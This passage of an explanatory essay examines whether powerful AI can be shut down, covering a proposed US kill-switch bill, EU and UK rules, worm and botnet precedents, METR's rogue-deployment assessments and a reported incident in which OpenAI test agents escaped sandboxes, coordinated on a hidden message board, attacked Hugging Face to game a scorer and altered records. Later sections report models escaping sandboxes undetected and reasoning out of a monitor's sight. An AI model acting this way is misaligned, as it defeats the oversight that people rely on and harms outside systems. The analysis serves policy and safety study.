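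The power to order a shutdown would belong to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency and after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
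- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Because concealment and interference count as incidents, officials could act before anyone died. The last item is so broad that it could cover much of the cheating described earlier. The bill addresses this by requiring any ordered action to be proportionate to the incident, which leaves a great deal to the Secretary's judgement.

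A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". The department would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order. That rule is a sensible answer to the delay that worries Colgan and colleagues.

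The penalties are weaker. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations. Anthropic spent over $100 million a day on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so a company of that size could treat the fine as a moderate increase in its costs. The department could also ask the Attorney General to sue, which would probably be a stronger deterrent.

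Colgan and colleagues argue that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision. This criticism only partly applies to the bill, which requires companies to have a working switch. But the switch acts on the model, the third of the six steps, and the bill gives nobody the power to disconnect a building from the network or the grid. The bill might not even help in their example of the agent in rented space. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million from its agent, and the developer, though large enough for the law to cover, doesn't control the firm's copy.

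The bill may also fail to cover the break-in at Hugging Face, which gave it much of its publicity. OpenAI disclosed the break-in two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in involved an unreleased model and began inside one of OpenAI's tests, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. One could argue that the test ended once the agents entered Hugging Face's computers. Legislators could settle the question by extending the definition to any system that leaves its test environment.

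As of late November the bill was with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. AI-safety groups praised it in Roll Call's report, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when something goes wrong. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) takes the opposite view. A compulsory switch could cause harm if someone used it wrongly on a system that other services relied on, and the bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure. But each company would control its own switch, so a saboteur would have to attack the companies separately.

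#### Britain and the European Union

The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) quotes the objection that the systems that matter most would come from the United States. Most of the world's AI hardware is there, which supports the objection. This is a good argument against relying on a British switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all, because American models also run in British data centres, and an agent in one of them could do its damage in Britain. If every country except the United States reasoned this way, their authorities would have no means of stopping a system on their own territory.

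Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 already requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the person overseeing one can interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those for hiring, credit decisions and the operation of critical infrastructure, and the requirement was not written with strong AI in mind. Specifying a safe state is useful because a system that controls a chemical plant can do more damage by stopping mid-process than by finishing.

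Article 14 does not directly cover a general-purpose model unless someone builds it into one of these systems. The Act separately lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This is closer to what Lieu and Moran propose, but it is a procedure for taking a product off the market, and its evaluations and correspondence would make it slow in an emergency that lasted hours.

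### Last resorts

If the authorities do not stop a dangerous system while it runs at one known site, their remaining options are far worse. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might conceivably use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity: electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI that would attack the rogue system. All three would have large side effects because people and the AI would depend on the same electricity, computers and networks, and none of these methods can reliably affect only the AI.

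A nuclear warhead exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden voltages in wires. At its peak strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put about 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire, possibly enough to destroy small components connected to it. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the strength tenfold, so the same wire inside would have about 50 volts across it. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones. The pulse might therefore leave the servers in a well-shielded data centre working while wrecking the power lines that homes and hospitals rely on.

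It would also take a great many warheads. One explosion produces a field of more than three-quarters of the peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, an area about the size of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Reaching a tenth of the Earth's land would take

0.10 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150

and the explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Even if they didn't, people would have crippled their own power and communications just when they needed them to fight whatever was left of the AI.

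Shutting down the internet sounds less extreme, but no one can do it with a single switch. One way would be to attack the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this directory, and nine of them are based in the United States, so the American government might be able to act quickly. However, other computers keep copies of the entries, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and do without the directory, which exists mainly for people's convenience.

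A second way is to interfere with the system that routes data between networks. This would require controlling nearly all the largest network companies at once, and most of them are probably outside the United States. A third is to disconnect equipment physically. There are more than a thousand exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but data would still travel by other routes, including satellites and private cables. Any of these methods would interrupt payments, public safety services and industrial controls. At best, they would contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

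Specialised AI would be more precise. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves onto as many computers as possible and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs, and "hunter/killer" programs that would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both are speculative, and a program that can enter computers all over the world without permission, multiply there, and defeat a highly capable AI would itself be very hard to stop. Vermeer concludes that no existing technical tool is likely to work reliably against an AI that has spread this far. He writes that the authorities might instead cut the power to a group of data centres or a region if they can still identify specific targets.

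## Stopping a system that has been copied or that people depend on

Any machine that runs an AI can be unplugged, but Axios says in its report on kill switches that a really strong system runs on many computers at once, so there is no single plug to pull. The report also quotes President Trump, who expressed the sceptics' intuition when he said that people would "always have something to stop them".

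Shutting down many copies of an AI is tedious but possible if somebody has a list of them and is willing to shut them all down. It becomes much harder once copies are running on machines that nobody has listed. Stopping an AI also becomes harder once so many people rely on it that nobody dares to shut it down, which can happen even if it has only ever run in one well-known building.

### Weights that nobody can recall

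Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because it knew where they were running. It announced the withdrawal on Friday 12 June, the day of the government's order. Late that day, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to cut off "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

No such order would work on an open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page and cancel the licence, but people who already have the weights keep a copy that runs without contacting the developer. Car recalls succeed because owners want the repair, whereas someone who deleted a downloaded model would be giving up something that works.

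A developer can do little to withdraw a model once its weights have been copied. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people could still find them easily.

A government could ban cloud companies from running a particular model, and most would obey. That would remove most of the copies, which would help if the danger comes from the number of copies. It would do little if even one copy is dangerous, because the people most likely to misuse the model are the least likely to obey the ban.

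An agent's controlling software is much easier to copy than its model. Colgan and colleagues observe that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, which is believable for the controlling software because it is a small program. On an ordinary device, though, that program has to send each request to a model on a remote server, and the company running the server can stop every such agent at once by refusing the requests. An agent escapes this control only if it has its own copy of the model's weights and the accelerators to run them.

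### Six properties that make a system hard to unplug

The essay *Can't we just unplug it?* lists six properties, any of which can make a system hard to switch off. It grew out of an AI researcher's answer to officials at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, who had asked whether people could just unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The table gives an example of each property from outside AI and the essay's suggested remedies.

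| Property | Example outside AI | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | In August 2012 faulty trading software lost the broker Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes | Build cautiously; faster shutdown helps a little |
| Concealment | Spray cans and refrigerators released CFC gases for decades before chemists worked out in 1974 that these destroy ozone | Tools for understanding models; limits on high-impact uses |
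| Redundancy | Swedish police seized the servers of The Pirate Bay in 2006, and the file-sharing site was back within days | None that the author could see |
| Dependence | Governments rescued large banks in 2008 because so much else relied on them | Avoid relying on unproven systems; plan for their loss |
| Defence | Tobacco companies held off regulation for decades with lawyers, lobbyists and sponsored research | Better security at organisations that hold weapons; smaller stockpiles |
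| Expansion | Australian cane growers released a few thousand toads in 1935, and there are now perhaps 200 million | License and monitor computing power before anything escapes |

Knight Capital's staff could have stopped their computers at any moment, but they took 45 minutes to work out what was wrong. Wiener's bottle factory has the same problem at a much slower speed. Living things can also come to depend on something that was once a poison. The essay gives the example of oxygen, which killed almost all earlier life when photosynthesis first put it into the air, and which most living things now need.

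The essay also discusses who would want each property. Developers have good commercial reasons to make a system fast, redundant and indispensable, while a misaligned system would have reasons to conceal itself, defend itself and expand. So an AI could become hard to unplug through ordinary business decisions, even if it never resisted anyone, and a model that accepts every shutdown request offers no protection if nobody is willing to send one.

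A data centre that keeps working when one server fails will still stop when its operator shuts down every server. Redundancy becomes a serious obstacle only when expansion has left no single operator in control of all the copies. The essay argues that controls on computing power would probably come too late to stop expansion once a self-copying AI was loose.

### What worms and botnets show

People have been fighting self-copying software for almost forty years. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, and a botnet is a network of infected computers that an attacker controls.

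In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that infected perhaps 6,000 of the 60,000 or so computers then on the internet. Specialists at several universities analyzed it and circulated fixes, and most sites were clean within days. Some administrators had disconnected their computers from the network, which protected the machines but also blocked the messages explaining the fix.

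The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had released a fix for the weakness it exploited, and infected millions of computers whose owners had not installed the fix. A coalition of companies and researchers took over the internet addresses through which Conficker's creators could have sent it commands. In a 2011 review, the coalition judged that it had kept the creators from using the infected computers but had failed to clean them up. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that nearly a million computers were still infected after six years, although Conficker's creators had abandoned it. It also found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

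Police takedowns have had similarly mixed results. In January 2021 police forces from eight countries seized the servers that controlled the Emotet botnet, and in April they used those servers to remove the software from victims' computers. Emotet returned that November, so the operation gave people about ten months' relief.

The WannaCry worm, which encrypted files on computers around the world in May 2017, including some in British hospitals, had a kill switch. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that the worm kept trying to reach a web address that did not exist. He registered the address, and the worm stopped spreading. Its code included a check that made it stop if the address answered, whereas an AI model's weights contain no such check.

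#### Where the comparison fails

Conficker was well under a megabyte in size and ran on almost any Windows computer. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, more than a million times as much. Sending it over a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁸ bits per second = 80,000 seconds

or about 22 hours, and most computers that received it could not run it. A million infected laptops are therefore of little use to a large model, which needs accelerators close together.

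The owners of those accelerators are also much more likely to notice an intruder. Conficker cost the owner of an infected computer almost nothing, so few bothered to remove it. The eight-accelerator server that one large model needs rents for $12 to $24 an hour, or roughly $105,000 to $210,000 a year, and a business will usually ask about a bill of that size. Small models that run on a gaming computer are easier to hide but less capable.

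In other ways, a capable AI agent would be harder to stop than Conficker. The coalition could make Conficker useless without cleaning any infected computers because the worm depended on orders from its creators, which an agent would not need. A worm also repeats the same few attacks until people fix the flaws it exploits, whereas an agent could look for new flaws. It could also earn money and rent hardware like any other customer.

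Whether a population of rogue copies grows depends on how fast it adds copies and how fast defenders remove them. If it grows by a share *g* each month, and defenders then remove a share *s*, its size changes each month by a factor of

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *s*)

If the number of copies grows by 20% a month, defenders who remove 25% of them each month will cut the total by more than 70% in a year, while defenders who remove only 15% will let it grow by about a quarter. Defenders have to remove copies faster than new ones appear, but they do not have to find every copy at once.

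Estimates of Conficker's peak vary from several million computers to about 15 million. If the peak was 8 million, and the number fell to 1 million over six years, it halved every two years, which is a removal rate of about 3% a month. At that rate, almost any population of AI copies that was still spreading would grow faster than defenders could remove it. Accelerators should be easier to clear than home computers, for the reasons above, but removal would slow as defenders cleared the easy cases and the best-hidden copies remained.

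### METR's two assessments

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, examines whether AI agents that had obtained their own weights could pay for hardware, multiply and avoid being shut down. METR's researchers found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents, but they disagreed about the scale it would be likely to reach. Finding no decisive barrier is a fairly weak result, because it means only that they identified no step that was certain to stop the agents. It leaves open how many agents would fail at one step or another.

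For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the organisation access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also shared private information about how they used and monitored the models. METR asked whether agents working inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

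METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, which its *Progress Report* (2026) calls "minimal", but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security and monitoring. So as of March 2026 the sceptics were right that people could probably have stopped such a deployment once they looked for it seriously, but could no longer assume that one would never start.

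Scarce hardware is less of an obstacle for an agent inside an AI company, because it already works among thousands of accelerators, where a few extra processes may not stand out. But the company owns the building and can switch off everything in it, which it could not do to copies elsewhere.

METR acknowledges limits to the assessment. A company could have left the exercise at any point without the public finding out, and could redact or anonymise its private information. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not firmly support and that mattered little to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the published report, and METR stands by its findings.

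The conclusion is also limited to models from nine months ago. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes that agents in the 44 incidents METR had collected broke out of test environments, gave themselves extra access and tried to cover their tracks. A more robust deployment would need these abilities, among others, but none of the incidents shows an agent sustaining such a deployment.

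### Who would lose what in a shutdown

An AI that never copies itself can still be hard to stop if enough people depend on it. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had outages at around the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, for 34 minutes, and more errors followed. Anthropic's outage affected its website, its programming tools and the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

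*Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) counts more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. These figures cover only people who reported a fault. Outages at a single company are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) calls it unusual for all three services to fail together. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said that a failure at its Memphis data centre had also affected other companies that use the site. Nobody has confirmed that the three outages had a common cause, but a business that used one of these services as a backup for another could have lost both.

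Everything was working again within hours, and most users probably suffered little more than a morning's inconvenience. Losses are much larger when essential work depends on the software. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion. Health companies lost the most, about $1.9 billion. A comparable failure of AI would do the most harm to businesses that had handed a job to agents and no longer employed anyone who knew how to do it.

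The June withdrawal lasted longer than any of these outages. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that access began to return on 1 July, nearly three weeks after the order. The economy kept running, although Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. But Fable 5 had come out only the week of the order, so few customers could have rebuilt their work around it, and all of Anthropic's other models stayed available. Withdrawing a model that people had used for two years would be a much harder test.

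### Why each party would hesitate

A small example shows why Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch. Suppose a company sees a sign that its model is about to do enormous damage, and thinks there is a 1% chance that the alarm is real. If it is real, the harm will be $100 billion, so the expected harm is

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

Stopping the model for a few days would cost the company $300 million and its customers another $300 million. Society as a whole would still gain, because the expected harm from leaving it running is $1 billion. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost business, it faces an expected loss of $100 million if it keeps the model running and a certain loss of $300 million if it stops it. The company therefore has a financial reason to keep the model running.

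Making companies liable for more of the harm would narrow this gap, although no company could pay for a catastrophe that cost more than the company was worth. The calculation also assumes that the company estimates the probability honestly. *Can we just pull the plug?* argues that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams, and a manager who doesn't want to turn one off can easily decide that the chance is 0.1%.

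Even a company that favours shutdown powers may object when a government uses them. Two days before the June order, Anthropic called for the American government to be able to block models with unacceptable risks. AsiaOne reports that it then complained that the order did not follow principles of fair and fact-based regulation, and that a narrow way around one safeguard did not justify recalling a model. The objection may have been correct, but owners will nearly always have one, and officials will have to judge it while the model is running.

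Customers may resist too. Dahlgren, in *Just switch it off*, expects most people to be reluctant to give up their favourite model, and *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that emotional attachment may create as much pressure against a shutdown as economic need. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who had grown fond of the older model protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI still retired GPT-4o six months later, so the protest delayed the shutdown but did not prevent it.

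Governments would worry about falling behind. If the United States stopped its leading models, China's would gain on them, and an American president might suspect that the alarm was mistaken or that a rival had staged it. A state gains nothing from running a system that it cannot control, so falling behind would no longer be a reason to keep the models running once everyone agreed that the danger was real. But the worry would be strongest before then, when a shutdown would do the most good.

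Shutting off access to a system also encourages others to switch to systems that the same government can't shut off. The June order applied to allies, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. Within about a week, the French and German intelligence agencies had turned to European companies, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026). It is healthy for those countries to depend less on any one American model, but it also means American officials can shut off less of the AI they use.

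### Falling back to a weaker model

A shutdown does less damage if something else can take over the work. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) advises officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt an incident. For a model that many people depend on, this could mean moving its work to an older, weaker model that the developer has more reason to trust. Hospitals prepare for power cuts in a similar way, by keeping generators for the most important equipment and testing them regularly.

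The main benefit is that people can afford to act on a warning that may be false. If the company in the example above could keep most of its customers by switching to an older model, the cost of stopping the new one might fall from $300 million to $50 million. That is less than the $100 million it expects to lose by doing nothing, so it would stop the suspect model without being ordered to.

Customers also need to prepare. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations must have a plan for one. For example, a bank might use AI to screen a million payments a day for fraud and send 0.5% of them, or 5,000, to human reviewers. If a shutdown forced it to use an older, less accurate model, that might rise to 2%, or 20,000. At 100 cases per reviewer per day, the bank would need 200 reviewers instead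 of 50. Unless it could find 150 more trained people at short notice, it would have to delay payments or let more fraud through.

As models improve, older models become less adequate as backups. A hospital's generator supplies the same electricity as the grid, but an old model may be unable to do the new model's job at all. This matters most in computer security. If a company relies on its best model to repel attacks by other AIs, switching to a weaker one during an attack could leave it exposed.

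The older model may also share the fault, since it probably comes from the same developer and had much the same training, though the fault is perhaps milder because the older model is less capable. Using a different company's model reduces this risk, but software and instructions written for one model often work badly with another. A fallback that runs in the same building would also fail if the authorities cut the power there.

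A company that keeps spare hardware, trained staff and a tested plan has higher costs in normal times than a competitor that doesn't, so few companies are likely to do it thoroughly unless customers or regulators insist. Regulators already impose such costs on hospitals and banks. With AI, they could start with uses where an interruption would put lives at risk.

### Whether governments would accept the cost

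Sceptics can fairly answer that governments have closed valuable industries before. On 11 September 2001 American air traffic controllers landed some 4,500 aircraft, all those flying over the country, in about two and a half hours. In 2020 governments closed shops, schools and borders to slow a pandemic, and the world's airlines carried about 60% fewer passengers than in 2019. Japan got nearly 30% of its electricity from nuclear power before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, but fourteen months later it had switched off every reactor.

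These cases show that people will sometimes switch off something they depend on. An economy that survived the closures of 2020 could survive a few weeks without its best AI models, at least for now. Fallbacks also worked in Japan, where power companies burned more imported gas and oil, and households and factories used less electricity.

But each of these closures followed a visible disaster. Governments do not ground airlines because an engineer thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack. An AI that concealed its plans might give officials only ambiguous evidence before it did serious harm. Many governments hesitated for weeks in 2020 even while people were dying in other countries. The precedents make it likely that a government would stop a valuable AI after a visible catastrophe, if it still could.

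They also concern things with known locations. Controllers could see the aircraft on radar, and nobody can copy a nuclear reactor overnight. Prohibition in the United States, which closed a large legal industry in 1920, is a closer parallel to banning a model that people have already downloaded. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level. Within several years it had recovered to 60% or 70%, because people could make alcohol in small, hidden places. Accelerators are far harder to make than alcohol, so a ban on selling new ones would probably hold better than Prohibition did, but people could still run a banned model on the accelerators they already had.

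## Why early warning is said to be urgent

A government that waits for a visible disaster before it stops an AI may find that copies are already running on machines it can't locate. People who want earlier action mostly reason from four premises, though they seldom set them out together:

1. Signs of danger will appear before the danger is irreversible.
2. Stopping AI is easiest while the most capable systems are few, large and costly.
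3. A response takes longer to prepare than the notice people will get.
4. A false alarm costs less than a missed one.

They conclude that governments and companies should prepare now and act on early signs without waiting for proof. Someone who doubts that signs will appear still has reason to prepare, because if the danger came without warning, people would have only the preparations they had already made. Doubts about the other three premises, however, do weaken the case for acting early.

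### What happened at Hugging Face

The clearest evidence on whether danger comes with a warning is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran these tests with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to find out what the models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible.

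Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for each other. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on this unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most already had the answers to their tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they expected it to reject answers obtained by cheating. They were wrong, and according to OpenAI the effort did not improve their scores.

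The table shows how many chances OpenAI had to notice. Most of the dates come from the company itself. The discovery on 27 June comes from Jackson and Ford (2026), *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, and the enquiry on 17 July comes from Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
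| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an automatic security alert, another team finds evidence of the message board |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashes the software that carries the board; security staff investigate and later rebuild it, which wipes the board as a side effect |
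| 8 July | Testing has resumed, and agents set up a new board |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face is at its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack and says so publicly |

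About seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the danger, but the leaders who handled the crash on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some of these signs. It also thinks that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company had such monitors at the time but was not running them on these tests.

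Nobody stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was under way. Wijk and colleagues found that it had largely faded by the morning of 12 July. They found that many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had finished their runs, and the rest were learning little of use. Other agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of its research computers. The incident is therefore weaker evidence that people can contain such a system than the phrase "contained and corrected" implies.

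OpenAI's correction was more impressive. It locked away the weights of the unreleased model that had led the attack, paused some of its training, and was still delaying its largest planned training run in late August. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, OpenAI now requires monitoring of their written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or testing. If the monitoring system raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

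Outsiders know less about the incident than the long reports suggest. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, and the company decided which dates they could examine. They needed AI models, including one that had taken part in the incident, to read most of the material. Ajeya Cotra of METR said the investigators did not think this model had deceived them but could not confirm that it hadn't, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

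### Whether it was a warning or an ordinary mishap

Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, saw little to fear. He argued that a system built for ExploitGym is supposed to break through restrictions and into servers, and he blamed the incident on a company that had become sloppy in a race with its competitors, not on a rogue agent. In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, Oli Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, compared the models to a dog that is asked to fetch a ball and, because the garden gate was left open, runs to a ball in the park. He argued that nobody would say the dog had gone rogue.

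Both wrote before the August reports, which only partly fit their account. The agents were only trying to get a passing grade. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT made a model more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test, so the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But unlike Buckley's dog, which does not know that the park is out of bounds, many of these agents recorded in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised or unethical, and then joined it. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. A few refused to take part, which shows that the others could have refused too.

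Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what it had been told, but argues that people who use this to play down the incident are missing the point. That seems right for early warning. Russell's coffee robot only does what it was told, but its operator should still want to know if it tampers with its off switch. Whether the AI counts as "rogue" matters much less than whether anyone could have foreseen a worse case from this one.

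Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, worried that people who overstated what the incident proved would look foolish later. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training. If so, the incident provides little evidence about whether such training works.

The Hugging Face incident did little harm, which reassured some commentators. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* compares them to people who feel only light rain from the first cloud of a hurricane and decide that the storm is mild. The comparison works if the danger is growing, and the models are certainly getting stronger. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" but that the models are now strong enough for a failed test to spill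 over into other people's systems. But defences are improving too, and people can fix the weaknesses an early incident exposes, which they can't do with a hurricane.

### Whether the next warning will be as clear

Cotra has written that, in her personal opinion, this may be the last clear warning people get. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people, so they discussed their plans openly in reasoning that investigators could later read. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7% of the transcripts they checked, an agent had made small alterations so that it appeared to have run a different command. Agents that tried as hard to deceive human investigators might leave much less evidence. Cotra also expects that within about six months of the August report, agents will be able to set up a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. She told Axios that relying on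 better test environments alone is a "losing battle", because the agents will be much more capable in six months.

Her prediction is a judgement she made after a week of reading alarming transcripts, but other researchers are measuring part of what she fears. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, add that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

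凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) reports results from a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the comparison managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. If an agent can form a plan without writing it down, a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can't catch that plan.

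In another experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The version tested was an early one with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

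Cheating can hide a model's abilities as well as its intentions. According to Fortune (2026), METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often during testing that METR could not say with confidence how capable the model was.

#### No fire alarm

Even a clear sign may not lead anyone to act. Yudkowsky argued this in a 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. He drew on a 1960s experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had people fill in a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When two other people in the room were actors who ignored it, only 10% did. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave, since people can often see the smoke for themselves. He predicted that no event would do the same for AI, and that whatever happened, respectable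 people could still say strong AI was far away.

The reaction to the Hugging Face attack only partly supports his view. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to face what the attack implied, and Newport and Cotra drew very different lessons from it. Yet OpenAI paused training, and more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. In Latané and Darley's terms, several people had visibly responded at once, which makes it much easier for others to respond too.

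### When stopping is easiest

OpenAI could lock the model away because it held the weights. It could not have done this with an open-weight model. The earlier points about hardware and copying strongly support the physical side of the premise that such systems are few, large and costly.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most inventions. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Early political action on AI has the same problem, because the systems are easiest to stop before there is much evidence that they are dangerous. Better evidence is the least controversial remedy, and it is the main thing that early warning can supply.

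The "few" also have to include all of the leading companies. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* guesses that stopping any one of them would slow AI by less than 10%, because its staff and computing power would go to its rivals. The guess may be too low for a company that is well ahead, but the reasoning explains why the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for an agreement between countries rather than just asking their employers to stop.

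Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports another way to limit the number of systems, which is to not release them. More than two dozen people familiar with the discussions told her that many employees no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and might be unrepresentative, but neither company denied the problem in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

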